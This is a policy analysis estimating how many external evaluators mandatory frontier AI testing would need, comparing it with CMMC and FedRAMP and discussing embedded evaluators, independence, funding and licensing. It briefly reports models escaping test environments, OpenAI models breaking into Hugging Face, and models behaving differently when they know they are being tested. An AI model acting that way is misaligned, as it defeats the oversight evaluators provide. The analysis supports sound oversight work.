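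On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its safety controls work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. A company might meet its commitment with a procedural audit, or it might ask evaluators to try repeatedly to break its safeguards, which would take different people and probably much more time.

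Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by promising to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first will be Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* reports that Anthropic also agreed in October to give this access to six researchers from the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR).

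OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI says it gives the evaluators some of the internal resources its own researchers have, depending on what each evaluation needs.

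| Measure | Who is covered | What gets checked | When | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds | Compliance with the rules on safety frameworks | Every year from 2028 | Yes |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that want state designation | Their expertise and independence | Criteria due by January 2028 | No |
| California AB 1405 | Anyone selling covered AI audits | Their registration and conduct | From January 2029 | Yes, for auditors |
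| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign the safety chapter | Models with systemic risk | During a model's risk assessment | Only by signing |
| June 2026 executive order | Developers that take part | National security risks of a model | Up to a month before release | No |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Whether safety controls work | Signed September 2026 | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Training, safeguards and internal use | Agreements from autumn 2026 | No |

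Only Illinois requires audits in the table, and most of that work is procedural. Demand for model tests comes mainly from promises that developers can change, so an evaluator deciding whether to hire staff has even less certainty about future demand than a C3PAO had.

### Who tests frontier models now

Only a few organizations outside the developers have a record of testing frontier models. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes them as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. The table lists the best known and some that have recently taken on related work.

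| Organization | Main field | Embedded work agreed in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR | How well models carry out long tasks on their own | Six researchers at Anthropic, and an agreement with OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | Deception and covert behavior by models | Six people at OpenAI for four months |
| Transluce | Tools for examining model behavior | Agreement with OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside a model | Agreement with OpenAI |
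| Faculty (Accenture) | AI consulting and safety work | Agreement with Anthropic |
| Redwood Research | Risks of losing control of AI | – |
| Irregular | Hacking and other cyber risks | – |
| SecureBio | Biological risks | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | Several security risks, for the UK government | – |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | National security risks, for the US government | – |

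These organizations can't easily replace one another. A biologist at SecureBio couldn't take over a hacking test from Irregular, and neither group would be the obvious choice to look for signs that a model is hiding its intentions. A count of all evaluators would therefore overstate how many could do any one kind of test, much as the total number of CMMC assessors could hide a shortage of lead assessors.

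The private groups are also small. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reported in March 2024 that METR had 20 employees and was the only safety-testing organization to have partnered with leading AI companies. METR has probably grown since, and other organizations have formed such partnerships. Even if METR now has 60 employees, its six researchers at Anthropic would be a tenth of its staff.

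Apollo's work at OpenAI shows how much effort a single assessment can take. A team of six will spend four months, or 24 person-months in all, examining four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Models do not do so even under strong tests.
- They have not tried to do so when OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

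OpenAI says its first embedded assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. They don't cover biological or cyber capabilities, so other evaluators would have to test for those.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and he expects METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but METR doesn't have to certify the whole company. A small team could still examine a few important questions well if it says clearly what it left out.

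### Why the wider AI assurance industry isn't a substitute

The pool looks much bigger if it includes everyone who sells some form of AI assurance. In *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the UK government estimated that 524 companies, only 84 of them specialists, supplied AI assurance in the UK and employed 12,572 people.

One of those companies might check whether a bank's lending model treats applicants fairly, and another might help a hospital document how it uses patient data. Their staff could serve as procedural auditors under a law like the one in Illinois, because they already know how to compare a company's records with its promises.

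Far fewer of the UK's 12,572 people could test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If 1 percent could, the UK would have about 126 such people, but that percentage is only an example. A government that relied on the total would overestimate its testing capacity, whereas officials who counted about 100 C3PAOs and overlooked their 1,000 assessors underestimated theirs.

Tom's Guide cites a much smaller number from the film *The AI Doc*, in which fewer than 200 people are said to focus specifically on AI safety, compared with more than 20,000 who work on artificial general intelligence. Such figures depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Many safety researchers work for the developers, so they couldn't serve as outside evaluators without changing jobs.

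### Why it is hard to add evaluators

CMMC can draw new assessors from certified professionals who are partway through training. Frontier evaluation has no equivalent pool of trainees, and the people best able to do it are often those the developers most want to hire. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI for three years before she left in 2022 to do outside testing. Evaluators can also leave for developers, and a nonprofit will struggle to match the salaries at a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

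Independence rules rightly slow some of these moves. Under AB 1405, an auditor can't assign someone to an audit if that person had a material role in the subject matter at the audited company during the previous 12 months. A researcher who leaves a developer may therefore have to wait a year before auditing the systems they know best, though they could audit a competitor in the meantime.

#### Money

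Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. A company that sells tests can hire more people when orders increase, but a nonprofit that refuses developers' money to protect its independence has to find donors first. Its staff, like FedRAMP's reviewers, won't automatically grow with demand.

Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly but is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. If nonprofits have to pay for their own work, commercial firms may grow faster, even when the nonprofits have more experience with frontier models.

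#### Conflicts of interest

Large consulting firms have the staff and money to expand, but they often have other business with AI companies. For example, Accenture and Anthropic run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

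The Illinois law forbids an audit if either party has "a financial interest in the other," but it is unclear whether a joint business group would count. A strict reading could exclude several of the firms best placed to hire hundreds of auditors, while a loose one would let a firm audit an important business partner.

Developers also worry that evaluators could have divided loyalties. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR could still send different people to Anthropic and OpenAI if the measure applied only to individuals, but it would have to choose between the two companies if the measure applied to whole organizations.

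Even the narrower version would reduce capacity. Suppose 12 evaluators can each complete three short tests a year for any developer, or 36 tests in total. If six of them spend a year embedded at one company, they may learn much more about it, but the other six can complete only 18 tests for all the other developers.

#### Access

Nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. In most frontier testing, the developer chooses its evaluators and negotiates what they may see. Under CMMC, a contractor also chooses its assessor, but it must pick an authorized one and open its systems to a standard assessment.

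Developers' control over publication can be a particular obstacle for new evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that returning evaluators control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports. A newcomer that can't publish unfavorable results will find it harder to build a reputation for independence, and developers and governments may then keep choosing the same few groups.

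Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. One of them said former colleagues had become afraid to talk. Evaluators with less help from employees would need more time to reach the same conclusions.

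Apollo has agreed not to publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to attest. The agreement protects confidential information, but independently confirming what employees have already said takes staff away from other questions.

Some tests also require a security clearance. An evaluator testing whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon may need to compare its answers with classified information. Government institutes can arrange clearances more easily than small nonprofits can, but the process takes time, as the background investigation does for CMMC assessors.

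#### Tests that models outgrow

A CMMC assessor can use the same 110 requirements for years, but frontier AI evaluators have to keep replacing their tests because a test that every new model passes can't measure differences in capability.

METR measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR said in 2026 that only 5 of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. If a model can do nearly all of the shorter tasks, its result depends mostly on those five. A single success or failure changes its score on them by 20 percentage points, so the result is very uncertain.

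New long tasks take a lot of work to make. If METR wanted 20 tasks of 40 hours each and had three experts try each one to find out how long it takes, the trials alone would need 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. Some of an evaluator's staff must therefore always be building tests, which lowers the share available for assessments, just as consulting does for CMMC assessors.

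Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that researchers still haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Results are less reliable for groups of AI agents than for a single model, because more things can affect the outcome. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is hard to know whether results apply outside the specific settings of a test. More staff would allow more tests but wouldn't solve these problems.

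### What happens when developers share an evaluator

When so few groups can do the work, several developers depend on the same ones. METR has agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. It has also documented a major security incident at OpenAI, alongside Redwood Research, and begun investigating incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide. These investigations can't be scheduled in advance, so if METR moves five people to an urgent case at one company, its tests for another may have to wait.

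Cyber testing could create a similar dependence. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine. After such an incident, an outside evaluator might have to stop work to review its methods. If several developers relied on it, they would all lose their outside cyber tests at once.

Developers can also stop evaluations, as Anthropic did when it temporarily halted its external cyber evaluations in 2026. Under a mandate, a similar halt could prevent a company from completing a required test even if enough evaluators were available. Lawmakers would have to specify whether the company could release its model anyway.

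A typical C3PAO has about ten of CMMC's roughly 1,100 assessors, so CMMC would lose about 1 percent of its assessors if one closed. If a government required outside cyber tests and only three groups of equal size could do them, losing one would remove a third of capacity. The other two would need time to negotiate access and learn how the developer's systems work before they could take over.

Developers that use the same evaluator can also share its blind spots. If Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on METR's tasks and those tasks miss a dangerous skill, both companies may conclude that their models are safe. A second evaluator would be more likely to catch the mistake if it designed its own tests. Hiring METR's former staff to repeat METR's methods would add capacity but protect much less against such errors.

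## Estimating the workforce for mandatory frontier AI testing

To estimate the workforce needed for mandatory outside testing of frontier AI models, a government needs to know how much work each test takes and how many tests it will require. Nobody keeps official counts of either, but evaluators have described some of their recent work in enough detail to replace a few of the guesses. Testing the leading developers' models would probably take a few dozen to a few hundred evaluators, while CMMC at full scale would need thousands of assessors.

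### How much work one evaluation takes

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that some outside evaluators get less than a week with a model before its release, while others get more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. At the other extreme, Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, or about 104 person-weeks. (A person-week is one person's work for one week.)

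Two METR projects fall in between. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The team reviewed data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to CNBC, METR supplied two employees and a contractor for a report on how OpenAI's models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face.

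| Evaluation | Time | People | Person-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either group's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under a week | 3 (assumed) | Under 3 |
| METR's report on the Hugging Face incident | A month (assumed) | 3 | 13 |
| METR's study of research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 3 (assumed) | 33 |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | 4 months | 6 | 104 |

The estimates below assume that testing one model in one field of risk takes 12 person-weeks, or three people working for 20 business days. This is more than is typical of current pre-release testing but much less than Apollo plans to use.

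Some of that time goes to arranging access and agreeing on what to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without its usual safeguards, the models' raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's communications and legal teams then had to approve METR's post. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public version after the companies had approved what it could disclose.

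METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, so there is no fee to compare with a C3PAO's. If an evaluator costs $400,000 a year, including overhead, 12 weeks of work costs about $109,000. The $400,000 is also an assumption, and the estimate leaves out computing, which developers often provide.

### The base case

Suppose a mandate covers eight developers, each with four major releases a year, and requires tests in four fields of risk:

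1. Eight developers with four releases each make 32 releases a year.
2. Testing each release in four fields takes 128 tests.
3. At 12 person-weeks each, the tests take 1,536 person-weeks.
4. If an evaluator works 44 weeks a year, that is about 35 full-time evaluators.
5. If evaluators spend half their time building new tests, it is about 70.

The assumption of eight developers is plausible, since six companies signed the White House accord. Four releases a year is realistic for a very active developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past evaluations, including reports on OpenAI models on five different dates in 2025. Other developers may release less often.

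The choice of four fields fits recent practice. OpenAI says outside groups tested GPT-5 for its ability to work alone for long periods, its tendency to scheme or deceive, its usefulness in planning laboratory work and its hacking skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should also look at information security, such as whether someone could steal a model, and at social harms, such as addiction to AI. Adding both to a mandate would make six fields.

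The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Person-weeks a year | Evaluators, testing only | Evaluators, half their time on building tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1,536 | 35 | 70 |
| 3 person-weeks per test | 384 | 9 | 17 |
| Six fields | 2,304 | 52 | 105 |
| 33 person-weeks per test | 4,224 | 96 | 192 |
| 104 person-weeks per field, once a year for each developer | 3,328 | 76 | 151 |
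| 104 person-weeks per field for every release | 13,312 | 303 | 605 |

The number of people needed depends far more on the depth of the tests than on the number of fields. But even if every release got an assessment as long as Apollo's in every field, the mandate would require only slightly more than half as many people as there were certified CMMC assessors in August 2026.

The estimates would rise if governments didn't accept one another's tests. Nearly 30 countries have supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). If three governments each required their own tests, the base case would grow from 70 evaluators to about 210.

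Money shouldn't be the main obstacle to a mandate on this scale. Seventy evaluators at $400,000 each would cost $28 million a year, or $3.5 million per developer. That is 0.7 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the Illinois law. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

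### Rare skills, busy months and independence

The base case of 70 evaluators is still large for this field. METR, by comparison, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC. Split across four fields, the 70 would provide about 17 people in each, who would spend roughly half their time on testing. If developers hired four of the 17 biology specialists, that field would lose almost a quarter of its capacity, and cyber specialists couldn't fill the gap.

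Busy months would also strain the workforce. Three releases in one month, slightly above the average of 2.7 at 32 releases a year, would require 144 person-weeks of testing, or 36 people at once if they had four weeks to finish. If releases fell at random, there would be about an even chance each year of at least one month with six or more. Six releases would need 72 people at once, slightly more than the entire base-case workforce, even if everyone stopped building tests. Developers often release models in response to one another, which makes clusters more likely than random timing would suggest.

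Independence rules could raise the total further. Testing one release in four fields within four weeks takes 12 people. If evaluators could work for only one developer, eight developers would need eight such teams, or 96 people. Each team would test for about 16 weeks a year and could spend the other 28 working weeks building tests, but it couldn't help test other developers' releases.

Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. This excludes many former employees, who are among the people who know most about frontier models. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time after they leave.

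### A mandate on companies that use AI

A mandate could also cover companies that use AI in their own products and services, such as banks and hospitals. If we assume that 1,000 of these companies would each need 20 person-weeks of assessment a year, the work would take about 455 full-time people. For comparison, a typical CMMC assessment takes roughly 7.5 person-weeks.

A workforce of 455 is smaller than CMMC's and less than 4 percent of the 12,572 people in the UK's AI assurance industry, many of whom already do similar work. But a mandate on whole industries would probably cover more than 1,000 companies. If it covered 20,000, it would need about 9,100 people, and the government would have the same trouble finding enough assessors that DoD had with CMMC.

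### Which CMMC and FedRAMP lessons apply

Announcing demand early and keeping to the timetable matter even more for AI than they did for CMMC. An assessor who trained for CMMC can still use most of that training after a one-year delay, but a test built for the models of 2027 may be too easy for those of 2028, so a delay could waste the work and money spent on it. A government could reduce this risk by promising to buy a fixed number of tests each year, whether or not the mandate starts on time.

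Governments should also check whether a shortage of evaluators is the main cause of delay. Charnock and colleagues warn that outside evaluations take up the time of developers' staff, who have to set up and supervise secure access. If a developer can support only two evaluations at a time, and each takes four weeks, tests in four fields will take eight weeks, even with enough evaluators to run them all at once. Under a one-month limit, two of the fields would go untested. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms of access and a dedicated contact at each developer. These changes could save more time than hiring evaluators.

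Negotiations over publication can also slow testing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. METR had to explain what it had left out without revealing it, a task that more evaluators wouldn't make easier.

CMMC assessors often get drawn into consulting and practice assessments, and AI evaluators could be drawn into similar work. Thezvi notes, for example, that Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. That work may be valuable, but a government shouldn't count it as outside testing capacity.

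### Where the comparison breaks down

CMMC assessors check a fixed list of 320 objectives, but AI evaluators have no equivalent list. Experts can also disagree even when they have the same data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team had some disagreements.

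Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The first level matches the best current practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors can't yet deliver the top two levels, the highest of which would rule out significant deception by the company. A law requiring the highest level today would fail no matter how many auditors it funded.

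A CMMC certificate lasts three years, but Brundage and colleagues say an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They recommend occasional in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's decision-making. They also recommend automated monitoring and extra reviews after major changes, so some of the work can't be scheduled a year ahead.

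Measuring the models is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a review of public models. The review lists 11 contributors, more than a fifth of METR's full-time staff if all are employees. They presumably didn't all work on it full-time, but the number suggests how much of an evaluator's effort can go into measurement.

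Finally, an evaluator has few possible clients. A C3PAO that loses a client has tens of thousands of others to approach, but with eight developers of equal size, an evaluator that upsets one could lose access to an eighth of the market. California Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful "because we want them to let us back in," Jefferson Public Radio reports. Adding evaluators could increase this pressure, since developers would find it easier to replace one.

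### Government testers or licensed private ones

Government testers don't depend on developers for income, and they can more easily get security clearances. The main US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has a budget of only $15 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year to do the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. The base case would cost a third of that. But FedRAMP's staff cuts in 2025 show how quickly a government can lose reviewers when its priorities change.

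Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* argues that in-house government testing would be costly and slow to build, and probably couldn't meet demand. Scale AI sells AI testing and had just won a role in the government's program. The argument is much stronger if a mandate covers thousands of companies than if it covers eight developers.

Private evaluators can expand faster. Vals AI, which builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, told CNBC that it had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government license private verification organizations. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft the bill, argues that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on developers for revenue could start approving whatever their clients want.

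In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl doubts that licensing would prevent this. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take their loans to whichever government-certified agency would rate them highest. An agency that refused to give a high rating would have lost business immediately, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away. Scholl expects AI auditors to compete on speed and cost in the same way. If developers choose their own auditors, adding more auditors would give them more options and could weaken the tests.

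The licensing body could assign an evaluator to each developer. Brundage and colleagues propose another option, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want accreditation to include endorsements for specialties. That would let a government count the people who could test for biological risks, for example, which it can't do now.

### Pooled funding

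Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators. Anthropic has also endorsed this idea. A fund could pay evaluators to build tests in months with little testing work, and no single developer could cut off their income.

But changing who pays has limits. METR takes no money from developers for its evaluations, yet it still depends on them for access and negotiates with them over redactions. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is at that level, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Even if a pooled fund paid SecureBio to do more, only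 Anthropic could give it more access.

A fund also needs someone to decide which evaluators to support. Developers in that role could favor lenient evaluators, and experienced evaluators could keep out newcomers.

### Spreading out the work or doing less of it

If developers staggered their releases, the base-case workforce could test them with little waiting. With 32 releases a year, testing would begin on a new one about every 11 days. But a developer might lose weeks of sales waiting for its turn, and agreements between competitors on release dates could raise antitrust concerns. A government could assign the dates instead, though it would then have a lot of influence over which company reached the market first.

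METR's Frontier Risk Report assessed each company's most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically instead of following public releases. Evaluators can plan such reviews well ahead and examine models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. But a company could train and release a much more capable model between reviews.

Testing by risk tier would reduce the total work. Charnock and colleagues suggest that limited access might be enough for a minor update, with deeper access for models that are much more capable than their predecessors. Suppose each developer has one such model a year, which needs 12 person-weeks per field, and three minor updates, which need three each. Testing would take 672 person-weeks instead of 1,536, or about 15 people instead of 35. Building tests would still take about 35 people, so the whole workforce would shrink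 from 70 to 50.

Someone has to choose the tier before the outside tests begin. If the developer chooses, it has a reason to call a major release a minor update. A short independent test of every model would help, but it might miss a dangerous skill that only specialists know how to bring out.

Automation would also save time. If it halved the work of running tests but not building them, the base case would fall from 70 people to about 52. However, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI found that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested. An automated test could record good behavior without showing why the model behaved well. METR also warned that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on its scoring judgments. Somebody still has to make those judgments, and an evaluator that used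 one developer's model to score another's would add a conflict of interest.

### Should a mandate wait for capacity?

Some people think governments should wait until there are enough good evaluators. Kevin Werbach, who heads an AI accountability center at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNBC that the evaluation field is "not robust enough right now." If a law required audits before enough people could do them well, developers would still have to hire someone. Weak auditors could then build businesses on bad work, and the public would trust their reports because the law required them.

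Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only because the law requires it. This can also make it harder for assessors to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Brundage and colleagues, who want auditing to grow quickly, also worry that it could become a box-ticking exercise.

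Supporters of a mandate reply that assessor capacity won't develop without one, because few people will build a career or a company around work that nobody has to buy. CMMC supports this argument, since its pool of certified assessors more than tripled as contractors prepared for a requirement with a set date. Bauer-Kahan adds that strong legal requirements can stop companies from testing their models just for show.

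The field can also attract evaluators without a mandate. METR and Vals AI both grew in 2026 although no US law required anyone to hire them. The Decoder reports that business customers and insurers could push developers toward audits without a government mandate. Koivula and Tlaie describe how more than 20 German entrepreneurs founded an inspection association after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865. It became the first TÜV, one of a group of organizations that now inspect products including cars and medical devices. The founders acted on their own initiative, so the example supports building institutions early but doesn't show that such institutions need a mandate.

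But voluntary demand can disappear. Much of the interest in evaluators in 2026 came after a series of serious incidents, and developers may lose interest if a few years pass without another or if an evaluator publishes something damaging. A legal requirement would give evaluators a better reason to train people for work that may be several years away.

The case for waiting is therefore much stronger for a mandate on thousands of companies than for one on eight developers. A government could announce frontier testing two years ahead, pay for tests in the meantime, and begin with the fields that already have experienced evaluators. It would also need a rule for when a developer can't find an evaluator. Under the EU code, the developer can go ahead without outside testing. A stricter law could have a government team do the test, or delay the release for a limited time while the regulator looks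 for an evaluator.
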